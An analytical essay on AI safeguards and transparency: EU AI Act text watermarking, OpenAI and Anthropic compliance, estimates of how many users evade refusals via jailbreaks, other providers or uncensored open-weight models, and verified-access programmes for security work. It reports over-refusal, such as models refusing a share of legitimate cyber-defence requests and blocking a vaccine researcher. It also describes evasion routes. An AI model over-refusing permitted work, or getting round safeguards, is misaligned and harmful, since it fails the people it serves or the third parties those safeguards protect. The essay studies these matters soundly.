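Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking costs into account. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. It covers open-source systems and foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. Information Age reports an exception for very short text, which makes sense because short text contains little evidence of a watermark.

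Rijsbosch and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. If marking cost that company 1% of its revenue, or €100 million a year, the threat of a fine alone would make compliance worthwhile only if the yearly chance of the maximum fine were above one in three. But the law should also reduce the loss of revenue, because unhappy users will find fewer unmarked rivals to move to. (How to make every provider share such a cost is a wider problem, which comes up again later.)

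A voluntary code of practice, finished in June 2026, sets out how companies can meet the duty. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code doesn't prescribe a particular technique because, as Nemecek and colleagues explain, no single technique yet has all four qualities the article requires. It also doesn't set a numerical standard for robustness, so for now providers test their marks by their own methods.

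The Act places no duty on end users, but contracts pass some of the burden on to them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that providers' terms of service must forbid users to remove the marks. A user who removes one could therefore break a contract without ever having heard of Article 50.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic have responded

The two companies have divided the burden differently. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes the plan OpenAI announced on 5 October.

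| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where text carries a mark by default | ChatGPT and Codex, for eligible users in the EU | Every product that uses a supported Claude model, worldwide |
| Business customers using the programming interface | Can switch marks on for some models | Get marks automatically |
| Who can use the text detector | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves | Eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational and civil society groups, and some businesses |

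OpenAI's approach burdens only users in the region where the law applies. It is also less useful to readers, because a French reader gets no help with text generated in Texas. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the marks to one region. Americans who dislike watermarks can therefore switch from Claude to ChatGPT, which is the risk OpenAI's users described in 2023.

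OpenAI lets business customers choose whether to turn on the watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to finished systems such as apps and websites, not to the models behind them. A small company that builds a writing app on OpenAI's model and forgets to turn on the watermark may therefore be the one that breaks the law.

OpenAI reports that, with a target of 1% false alarms, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It found the mark in far fewer passages on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. A 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 100,000 of every 10 million human texts, so OpenAI has a sound reason for keeping the detector off the public web. But this also means an accused student can't run the test.

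Ordinary readers, whom watermarks are supposed to help, can't check text with either company's tool. For now they benefit only when a journalist or regulator checks something for them. OpenAI and Anthropic do both offer public tools for checking their own images.

The early evidence of compliance comes mostly from the companies themselves. By 3 December, the day after the grace period ended, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, many of which predate the August deadline. According to the page, six older models may not carry the mark reliably in every configuration. In October, OpenAI promised to start marking European text within weeks, but TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's guide to the subject, could not confirm by 6 November that the marks had reached individual users.

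A regulator could get better evidence by repeating the 2025 count for text. It would buy ordinary accounts, generate a few hundred passages with each system, mix them with human writing and send them all to the provider's detector without labels. This would measure both missed watermarks and false alarms. A low detection rate on fresh, unedited text would be a clear sign of failure, and so would reporting results only for long passages on easy subjects.

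### Counting AI text without accusing anyone

Susser and colleagues propose using watermarks to measure how much AI-generated material a website, university or music service contains, without trying to identify individual items. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease. The method suits text well because a watermark too weak to show whether a single text is AI-generated can still give a good estimate across many texts.

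Suppose a site has 1,000,000 posts and its detector catches 80% of marked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 89,000 posts, or 8.9%. The site can estimate the true share as follows:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.089 - 0.01}{0.80 - 0.01} = 0.10$$

About 100,000 posts therefore carry a mark. The detector correctly flagged 80,000 of them and wrongly flagged 9,000 human posts. Those 9,000 errors would do serious harm if the site punished each author, but the formula subtracts them from the total. The estimate is accurate only if the detection and false-positive rates are. If editing had cut the real detection rate to 40%, the site would flag 49,000 posts and estimate the share at 4.9%, about half the true figure. The estimate would also miss all text from models that don't add marks.

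Most of the ChatGPT users in the 2023 survey feared false accusations, and nobody can be accused on the basis of an aggregate count alone. But a detector that can check a million posts can usually check one. A university that promised only to count could still test a single essay when a lecturer became suspicious, so students would have to rely on its promise. A provider could protect them better with a detector that accepts only large batches and reports the share of watermarked text with a little random error, which would make it hard to learn anything about one essay by adding it to a batch. The text detectors that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer check individual passages.

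Using watermarks only to count AI-written texts does less for people who object to the consequences of the count. Susser and colleagues suggest that a university that finds a lot of AI-written coursework might change how it assesses students. If it brought back handwritten exams, students who had never used AI would have to take them too. An employer could measure how much of a department's writing comes from AI, and in a department of three people that would come close to measuring individuals.

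Some users may also fear that a mark could identify them. Susser and colleagues warn that providers could personalise watermarks to point to a particular account, and that their usefulness for surveillance might even become the main commercial reason to adopt them. They consider personalised marks much less realistic for text than for images or video, because text offers too few free choices to hold a strong one. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing about the user. Aggregate counting doesn't require personal marks, but a provider could still add them.

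Protecting users this way would leave readers with less information. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular article would learn, for example, that 10% of the site's articles came from AI, but not whether that one did.

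## Estimating how many users evade a safeguard or change models

A safeguard protects third parties only if some of the people it stops can't get the same help elsewhere. Assessing a safeguard therefore requires a rough estimate of how many users give up and how many find a workaround, from rewording a request to using another model. The workaround that takes the most work is running an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses. Evidence of each of these reactions is found in a different place.

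| Response | Effort | Evidence it leaves | What the evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | None | The conversation ends | Whether the user went to another model |
| Reword the request | Seconds or minutes | Similar requests in a row in the provider's logs | Whether the user was clearing up a misunderstanding or disguising a harmful aim |
| Look for a jailbreak | Minutes or hours, repeated when a method stops working | Posts in public communities, adverts in illicit markets, flagged conversations | How many readers try what they find |
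| Use another provider | Minutes, and perhaps a second subscription | Surveys and app-usage figures | Whether a refusal was the reason |
| Run an uncensored model | Hours, some skill and a suitable computer | Published models and the applications built on them | Who uses them, how often and for what |

The order is approximate, since someone with accounts at two providers can change models faster than they can find a jailbreak. A provider also can't tell from its logs which users gave up and which left for a rival, because the conversation ends either way. Rewording is the easiest response to count. In the logs Kireyev studied, it was so common that one model's refusals appeared to keep people engaged.

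### How many people try to get a refused answer

The best figure for the general public comes from a British survey reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). The survey screened a representative sample of 3,270 adults in June and July 2024 and found that 36% used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 906 weekly users whose full answers were analysed, 231 had tried at least once to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. That is about a quarter of the 906. The paper reports 28%, which leaves out some respondents.

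Most of the others had no reason to try, because 483 people said no chatbot had ever refused them anything. Of the 338 who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question, 68% had tried to get the answer anyway. The 68% figure is more useful to a provider considering a stricter filter, because if more people meet refusals, more will probably try to get past them.

Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, so they count people who patiently rephrased a misunderstood question as well as people who copied a ready-made jailbreak. Respondents gave mostly mild motives. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information were about equally common, and many people gave more than one. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. People planning a crime have an obvious reason not to mention it in a survey, so these answers are weak evidence about them.

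Counting jailbreak attempts in conversation logs doesn't depend on what people admit, but it does require deciding what counts as an attempt. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian combined six public collections containing 2,224,629 conversations. They counted an attempt wherever an automated tool scored the user's text as toxic, and found 110,229 such conversations, or about 5%. In a third of those, the model's reply was also toxic.

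This measure is crude because it counts a user who swears at the chatbot and misses one who politely asks for malware. Some of the conversations also come from hacking conferences, where people were testing the models. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people try to evade safeguards. The trend is more informative because the same errors should recur each month. In the one collection that covers a long enough period, users' toxicity stayed roughly level, while the models' toxicity dropped in June 2023 and largely stayed down. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates. People apparently kept asking at about the same rate even though they succeeded less often.

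Public communities provide a much larger but less precise number. In December 2025 Reddit closed a forum about getting past AI safeguards, which had over 229,000 users according to PiunikaWeb (2025). People can join such a forum with one click and never use what they read there, while others read without joining. Closing the forum made demand harder to measure and may not have reduced it much.

The counts from illicit markets are small. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a search of three underground forums that collected 16,106 listings, of which 32 involved uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted finished applications, and the other 12 gave instructions for building one. But a single listing can bring in thousands of customers, and a search for the names of known models misses sellers who don't say which model their product uses.

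Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, tracked criminal demand through 97,895 cybercrime forum threads containing AI-related keywords. The threads dated from November 2022 to December 2025, and the researchers later extended the collection to July 2026. Chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime attracted many requests for free access but few reports of success. Interest in them declined from early 2024, and forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. By late 2024 many were frustrated because working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums in 2026, though the methods had become more elaborate.

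The forums are open to anyone, so they reveal little about invitation-only groups, and a criminal with a good method may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods would normally have led to a visible trade in tools and services, which they didn't find. This argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercriminals but weak for intelligence agencies, which have no reason to sell anything.

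Many of the criminals in this study didn't need a jailbreak. They mostly used mainstream models for routine programming, such as fixing errors, which looks the same whether or not the finished program is legal. A safeguard that blocks openly criminal requests doesn't stop this work, so it counts as neither a stopped attempt nor an evasion.

### What refusals do to market share

Changing providers is easier to model than jailbreaking, because researchers can observe people choosing between models. Kireyev and Vitorino fitted a discrete-choice model to data from LMArena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena. This kind of model assigns each option a utility (a score for how attractive it is) and predicts how often people will choose it. Theirs covers whether people write safe or risky prompts and which language model they prefer, given that it might refuse.

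Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but they refused more often. These refusals made the market less concentrated, because weaker open-source models could compete for risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could make the market more concentrated in favour of proprietary models.

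A logit, the simplest common form of discrete-choice model, shows how this works. With two models whose utilities are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the share of choices that go to the first is

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2}}$$

Suppose a proprietary model has a utility of 1.0 and an open one 0.5. Users then choose the proprietary model 62% of the time and the open one 38%. If refusals cut the proprietary model's utility on risky prompts by 0.8, to 0.2, its share of those prompts falls to 43%.

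The effect on the whole market may still be small. If only 5% of prompts are risky and people choose a model separately for each prompt, the proprietary model's total share is $0.95 \times 62.2\% + 0.05 \times 42.6\%$, or 61.3%, a loss of about one percentage point. In a profession where 90% of prompts are affected, its share by the same calculation is about 45%. A provider that tracks only its total share could therefore fail to notice that it has lost a large part of one profession's work.

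A uniform rule would subtract 0.8 from both models' utilities on risky prompts and restore the 62% to 38% split. But this assumes that people must choose one of the two. If they can also choose an uncensored model whose utility stays at 0, that model gets 26% of risky prompts before the uniform rule and 34% afterwards. Stricter rules for every provider can therefore send more risky work to tools outside any provider's control.

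These shares probably understate how far refusals push people towards permissive models. A simple logit assumes that people who leave one model spread across the others in proportion to their existing popularity, but someone who leaves because of a refusal is likely to look for a model known to refuse less. The LMArena data, however, probably overstate the effect, because voting for another model there takes far less effort than switching to it. The study is therefore better evidence of which models gain from refusals than of how many customers would move.

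### What people say about switching

Researchers can survey users directly about why they switch. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, posted in March, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology communities on Reddit. Among 170 users with complete answers, 82% used at least two assistants. Of the 170 people who described their biggest frustration, 15% named censorship, the most common complaint after made-up facts (22%).

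Users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, rated its content policy their most important reason for choosing it, at 3.69 out of 5, the highest rating for content policy on any of the seven platforms. But only 26 people rated Grok, which leaves a margin of error of about half a point, and only six had switched to it from another main assistant. Most of its users were on the free plan, so some may have started using Grok in addition to a rival they already subscribed to.

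The sample consists largely of enthusiasts, who find it easier than most people to use several models. The June 2026 survey that put a price on privacy covered American users generally, and it also found signs that people choose different assistants for different tasks. Claude handled a third of coding tasks, although its overall share was only 7%. Such habits are stronger evidence than stated intentions, such as those of the ChatGPT users who told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less if it alone added watermarks.

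One researcher described switching models while designing epitopes, the parts of a virus that the immune system recognises, for a Lassa fever vaccine. The Nigerian government had called for vaccine research after a resurgence of the disease. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the task as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped much more, and the researcher now has designs ready for laboratory work. The researcher asked whether such a safeguard reduces biological risk or only sends people to a system with different thresholds.

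If the work was as harmless as it sounds, the refusals protected nobody, and the researcher lost little from them because DeepSeek helped instead. The account shows that safeguards can push users away in a field where providers are especially worried about misuse, but it can't show how common such switches are or whether DeepSeek would have been as helpful with something dangerous.

### Why Grok's decline is hard to interpret

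Grok, which has a permissive content policy, grew in early 2026 and then lost users. Fortune (2026) reported in February that its share of the chatbot app market had reached a record 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. But the app's average daily users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, according to figures from the web-traffic company Similarweb in Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). Grok had been second among chatbot apps in January and was now fifth, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If many people chose a chatbot for its permissive content policy, one might expect Grok to have kept growing.

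This is some evidence against the idea that permissiveness alone wins a large market, but the fall could have other explanations. Rivals may have improved faster. Permissiveness may also have driven people away. In early 2026 Grok's image generator produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, and Hughes and colleagues note that the controversy led to calls to ban X, the social network Grok was part of. Curiosity about the image generator may also have inflated the January figures.

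The fall also depends on which users are counted. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* reports that monthly users of Grok's AI features rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million on 31 March. This is a broader group than daily users of the app. The two sets of figures are compatible because the reported fall in app use came between March and April.

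The mix of people using Grok was also changing. *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026), a Morning Consult survey memo from May, reports that active use had risen 1.5 percentage points since January. It had risen 3 points among people with incomes under $50,000 and fallen 7 points among those earning over $100,000. A permissive policy might attract some groups while better answers elsewhere attract others, and researchers can't separate the two effects using only the change in total use.

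Figures from later in the year are even harder to attribute to content policy. According to Apptopia, an app-analytics company, daily use of chatbot apps in the United States fell for three months in a row up to August. Even excluding Microsoft's Copilot app, whose use was collapsing, it was 13.9% below its May peak. A better test would compare how use changed after one provider altered its filters on a known date, both for affected subjects, such as virology, and for unaffected ones, such as cookery. A general decline or a rival's new model should affect both.

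### Why counting uncensored models doesn't count their users

When people run a model on their own computer, no provider has a record of their conversations, so researchers count the available models and applications instead. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a census of public repositories, where developers publish models and code. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 copies compressed to run more easily on ordinary computers. It also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models.

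The census classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. It classified the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous. These could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, so the census doesn't show that they are harmless. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all applications.

Developers published about 89 new uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a new program automated most of the work. After that, they published about 338 a month. But the number of new applications had started to climb in mid-2025, before that program existed. 10a Labs links the earlier rise to easier ways of downloading and running models. Use therefore seems to depend more on convenience than on the number of available models.

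A repository might have no users or a million. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, which raised the count without necessarily adding users. Some people copy models in bulk with semi-automatic systems. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each. A star is roughly a bookmark, so such a low average suggests that many of these projects have a small audience. But 110 of the application repositories mention the messaging service Telegram, where one copy of a program can answer many people who have never heard of an uncensored model.

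The copies matter for enforcement because removing an original leaves them available in other accounts and on other sites. A regulator that counts removals may therefore not learn whether access has fallen.

People also run open models for reasons unrelated to refusals. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions from 2023 to early 2025 in a large Reddit community for people who run models on their own machines. Members wanted to keep their data private, to experiment, to escape censorship, and to avoid depending on a company that might change or withdraw its product. Even a perfect count of people running such models would therefore overstate how many had left because of a safeguard. The main deterrents to running them were the effort of learning the software and the better performance of proprietary models.

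### From stopped attempts to prevented harm

Displacement is the share of stopped harmful uses that succeed with another tool. Net protection is what remains after subtracting them:

$$\text{net protection} = \text{harmful uses stopped} \times (1 - \text{displacement})$$

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts, all of which would succeed without a safeguard. The safeguard stops 900, but 540 of those (60%) then succeed with other tools, so it prevents 360 harmful uses. If the safeguard costs users and the provider $90,000 in total, that is $100 per attempt stopped but $250 per harmful use prevented.

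| Displacement | Harmful uses prevented | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | $100 |
| 20% | 720 | $125 |
| 60% | 360 | $250 |
| 90% | 90 | $1,000 |

A provider that reports only the 900 stopped attempts is using the top row, which is correct only if nobody tries anything else. A critic who says that attackers can always use another model is assuming 100% displacement, which is beyond the bottom row. The cost per harmful use prevented rises steeply at high displacement, so an increase from 80% to 90% raises it much more than an increase from 10% to 20%.

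It is better to count people or projects than requests. If one attacker rewords a request nine times and succeeds on the tenth, the logs contain nine stopped attempts even though the safeguard failed to stop the attacker. An attacker with several accounts can still appear as several people.

Averages can also hide the most dangerous cases. For example, 10 of the 900 stopped attempts might come from a skilled group whose success would do as much harm as the other 890 combined. If all 10 succeed elsewhere, along with 530 of the others, displacement is still 60%, but the safeguard has prevented 40% of the stopped uses and only about 20% of the harm. This pattern is plausible because Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise fairly positive about safeguards, say that safeguards can't deter motivated attackers.

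### When a weaker substitute still leaves some protection

The calculation above counts success with another tool the same as success with the original, but the other tool often takes longer, costs more or gives less complete results. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people who couldn't find a lasting way past mainstream safeguards turned to models they could run offline. Jailbreaks keep working on these models because nobody updates them. But they were generally much less useful, ran more slowly and needed a lot of computing power.

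Delay protects people when the opportunity for harm is short. Suppose the 900 stopped attempts were all aimed at a newly discovered software flaw, and most organisations install the fix within ten days. If 180 of the 540 displaced attackers get a working attack only after their target has installed the fix, the safeguard prevents 540 intrusions instead of 360, and the cost per prevented intrusion falls from $250 to about $167. Delay helps much less against a harm with no deadline, such as a plan to make a poison.

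Effort matters too, especially for harms that people commit casually and in large numbers. In 2023, Hughes and colleagues found a forum seller offering fake nude images of real women at $1 each. Buyers had to find a seller and pay, whereas in early 2026 anybody could make such images with Grok in moments, and many people did. Far fewer people will humiliate a classmate if it takes some trouble than if it takes one tap. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of these services to gauge how well safeguards work. A rising price would suggest that the images had become harder to make, although it could also mean that more people wanted them.

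A safeguard provides almost no protection if an equally good substitute is available. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the exploit demonstration that had caused the concern. Blocking that task on Fable alone could delay an attacker only by the time it took to open another model. A safeguard can also lose value over time, because a capability that only one company's model has today may be in a free download next year. An estimate of displacement therefore needs a date and a list of the substitutes the tester considered.

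### Putting a range on displacement

Displacement is easier to estimate in two parts, because different evidence bears on each:

$$\text{displacement} = \text{share who try another tool} \times \text{share of those who succeed}$$

If 75% try and 80% of them succeed, displacement is 60%.

To estimate the success rate, a provider can have authorised testers submit a sample of stopped requests to the main substitutes under controlled conditions, then ask experts whether the results would have helped. This is expensive and needs careful security, but it doesn't rely on attackers to report their own successes. Testers may be more skilled than typical attackers, which would make the estimate too high.

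The share of users who try another tool is harder to measure. The British survey's 68% is a starting point for ordinary users, but it includes any attempt to get round a refusal, even with the same chatbot. Forum discussions are a better source on criminals, but they give very little indication of how many gave up without posting. Investigators sometimes recover a suspect's records from several services. Those records would be better evidence, although they cover only people who got caught.

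The evidence is too thin to support a single figure, so a range is better. If between 50% and 90% of stopped attackers try another tool, and between 60% and 90% of those succeed, displacement is between 30% and 81%. The safeguard in the example then prevents between 171 and 630 harmful uses, at a cost of between $143 and $526 each. A more precise estimate is unnecessary if the safeguard would be worth having even at $526 per use prevented. If it would be worth having only below $200, better tests of the substitute tools could change the decision.

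An estimate is probably wrong if it treats every user who leaves as an attacker, or if it counts downloads of uncensored models as harmful uses. It is also suspect if the provider last tested the substitutes before a major new open-weight model came out. A fall in harmful requests also needs checking, because attackers may have moved to tools where misuse monitoring can't detect them.

Studies should estimate displacement separately for honest users and attackers, because honest users can't always use the same substitutes. A bank may let its security team use only two models, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patient data to a foreign company or run software that its staff haven't approved. Attackers aren't bound by such rules, so in a field where good substitutes exist, a safeguard can do little to stop them while still blocking professionals who obey their employers' rules.

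## Verified access for people whose work is blocked

Professionals who can't switch to another model need a legitimate way past a safeguard that blocks their work. Verified access gives them one, but they have to spend time getting verified, provide identity documents and give up some privacy. The strict safeguard still applies to everyone else.

Verified access is worth the trouble only if safeguards block a lot of legitimate work and the provider can't take users' word for what they are doing.

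### How often models refused cyber defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the work was legitimate, so every refusal was a false alarm. Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%.

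The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses in advance), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 18.9% of those about incident response. They never refused to help with log analysis, which uses few attack-related terms. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

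Models refused students who said they had permission more often than those who didn't (21.8% versus 11.6%). The students who claimed permission may have been asking for riskier things. To check, the researchers removed the claims of permission, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But they apparently rewrote only requests that the models had already refused. A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so rerunning only the refusals would probably lower the rate even with no change in wording. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack term and a claim of permission seems to be based on only about ten conversations, judging by the other percentages.

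The 12.2% is also approximate. A program looked for typical refusal phrases, and the paper counts vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says vague answers would raise the figure. The researchers all work for Scale AI, whose business includes evaluating models, and they recommend new evaluations. None of this casts much doubt on the main finding that these models often refused honest defenders, but that finding is weak evidence of how often current models do.

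A typed claim of permission is poor evidence because an attacker can type the same claim. Campbell wants authorisation to be a signal in the system rather than text in a prompt. Verified access does roughly that, since the provider checks the applicant once and attaches the result to the account.

### The case for doing without the provider's permission

Cisco Talos would rather take the decision away from providers. In its August argument about the "safety penalty," it also says that defenders used to get a much better model in exchange for putting up with refusals, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, verification is less worthwhile too, because a professional could get similar help without showing anyone a passport.

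Talos suggests that security teams measure how often models refuse their requests, and then host their own model, rent space for one, or keep one in reserve for tasks their main model refuses. Its most ambitious idea is a shared model without a provider's safeguards, which an industry's members would fund and govern. The members would have to agree on rules for its use, and they would all need it at once if the whole industry were attacked.

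These options suit organisations with money and expertise. As Talos acknowledges, Hugging Face could switch models during its July investigation because hosting open-weight models is its business. A town's water company probably couldn't do the same. Cisco, as a security vendor, also gains if companies manage more of their own defences. For most small teams, a good verification programme would be cheaper than running a model themselves.

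### What the programmes ask for and unlock

The table compares the tiers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with those in OpenAI's Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, as of around the start of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target wait | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID, plus registration details and security controls for organisations | Two days | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
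| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of testing work, such as certifications, and strict security controls | Two weeks, currently longer | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | None | Attack tests on systems such as power grids |
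| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity check, plus a hardware security key for individuals | Not stated | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Details of the organisation and its security work | Not stated | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models |

Every Anthropic tier includes Mythos, the version of its top model with fewer safeguards. In April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools more widely. Now an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for its specialised cyber models, and Daybreak Blue leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

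Anthropic requires data retention so it can monitor approved users, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention for internal work. OpenAI treats retention separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention.

Anthropic's target waiting time has changed. In July, when there was a single tier, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave a target of two business days. An October version of *Cyber Verification Program* gave seven. On the current page, Anthropic again gives two days for Defense Access but attributes delays in Red Team Access to high demand. These figures are targets and don't show how long applicants actually waited.

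Figures on approvals are scarce. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. It didn't give the number of applicants, so readers can't calculate an approval rate. Anthropic's programme page gives no approval figures. The company acknowledged in July that it would occasionally turn down eligible applicants by mistake.

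Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one applicant published, also limits the approval to one organisation and to the uses described in the application. Anthropic can revoke the approval if the work goes beyond those limits. Anyone who wants to use the model on a client's systems needs a second approval.

Biologists have far fewer options. On 27 August, Anthropic announced that it was setting up a programme with the US government to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants but didn't say how many, what evidence they had provided or how long they had waited. Other biologists were limited to Opus. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, which reviews their biosafety and security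 controls. OpenAI concedes that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

### Checking the Estonian engineer's complaint

techtipsy, the Estonian engineer whose one-line fix Claude interrupted, made four claims about Anthropic's programme on 19 November. Three are broadly right.

The engineer expected to wait several business days, which fits both the current two-day target and the seven-day target in October. Applicants have to show a passport or another government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Approval isn't guaranteed, but rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

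Applicants with an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos could keep it under both the October rules and the current ones, so the claim that applicants forfeit any exemption is too broad. Other applicants would have to let Anthropic store their data, which made the worry about trade secrets reasonable for many small businesses.

The engineer may not have needed the programme for the fix, because Anthropic lets everyone patch known issues. But Defense Access covers the sort of work involved in proving that the flaw was real, which techtipsy says the open-weight model did. So the programme could probably have helped, but only after a wait longer than the job. Someone who does security work every week can apply once and benefit for months. For an ordinary programmer who is blocked twice a year, applying may take more time than it saves, which is a good reason to keep false alarms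 low for people who will never apply.

### Who can't get in

Independent maintainers of open-source software can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, but not for the tiers that allow exploit development or penetration testing. A self-employed penetration tester cannot apply for those tiers either, even with the same skills and contracts as one at a large firm.

Anthropic lets small testing firms without an industry accreditation or similar credential qualify if they have a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These are sensible checks against fake companies, but they exclude new firms and those with only one certified tester. Subscribing through another product can also be an obstacle. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, told a customer in the support forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity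 Verification Program* that only Cursor's enterprise teams could join.

Students like those in the competition could apply for the lower tiers themselves, or have their university apply. They would need a paid plan, and OpenAI rejects anyone under 18. It also requires individuals to own a physical security key. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

Researchers in some countries face a barrier that better paperwork can't remove, because Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel access. A government could order an honest company to hand over its account, which would put third parties at risk. But researchers then bear the burden of laws they didn't write, as do the people whose systems go unprotected. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, whereas OpenAI lists defence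 and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This should help organisations that can pass the checks but lack the money or staff to use the models, though it doesn't help researchers in excluded regions.

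### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Relaxing a safeguard for verified users makes their accounts more attractive to thieves than ordinary ones. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their access keys at least every seven days. A thief who copied a key at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average, if nobody noticed. The company will stop allowing long-lived keys on 15 December.

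For individuals, OpenAI relies on the hardware key, which holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. But someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave 1 September as the deadline for existing members, but OpenAI's current guidance says 1 October.

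A properly verified person can still misuse the access. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers, and its monitoring is meant to catch misuse afterwards. That monitoring is weaker for organisations exempt from data retention. They can combine relaxed safeguards with zero data retention, which removes two protections for third parties.

The identity check can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised, but honest members who lost access through its mistake had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

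### Blocking, verifying or opening up one task

Writing a working demonstration of a software flaw is one example of a dual-use task. A provider could block it for everyone, allow it only for verified users, or allow it for everyone. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose 10,000 honest professionals would each gain $500 a year from the model's help. Another 200 people would each use it for an attack that does $50,000 of harm, but 60% of them would succeed with another tool anyway, so open access adds 80 attacks. Under verification, 8,000 professionals apply and 7,000 get approval. Each application costs $60 in the applicant's and the provider's time. Ten attackers get in through stolen accounts, false documents or jobs at approved companies, which adds four attacks.

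| Compared with blocking everyone | Verified access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to honest professionals | $3,500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Cost of applications and reviews | $480,000 | $0 |
| Harm from added attacks | $200,000 | $4,000,000 |
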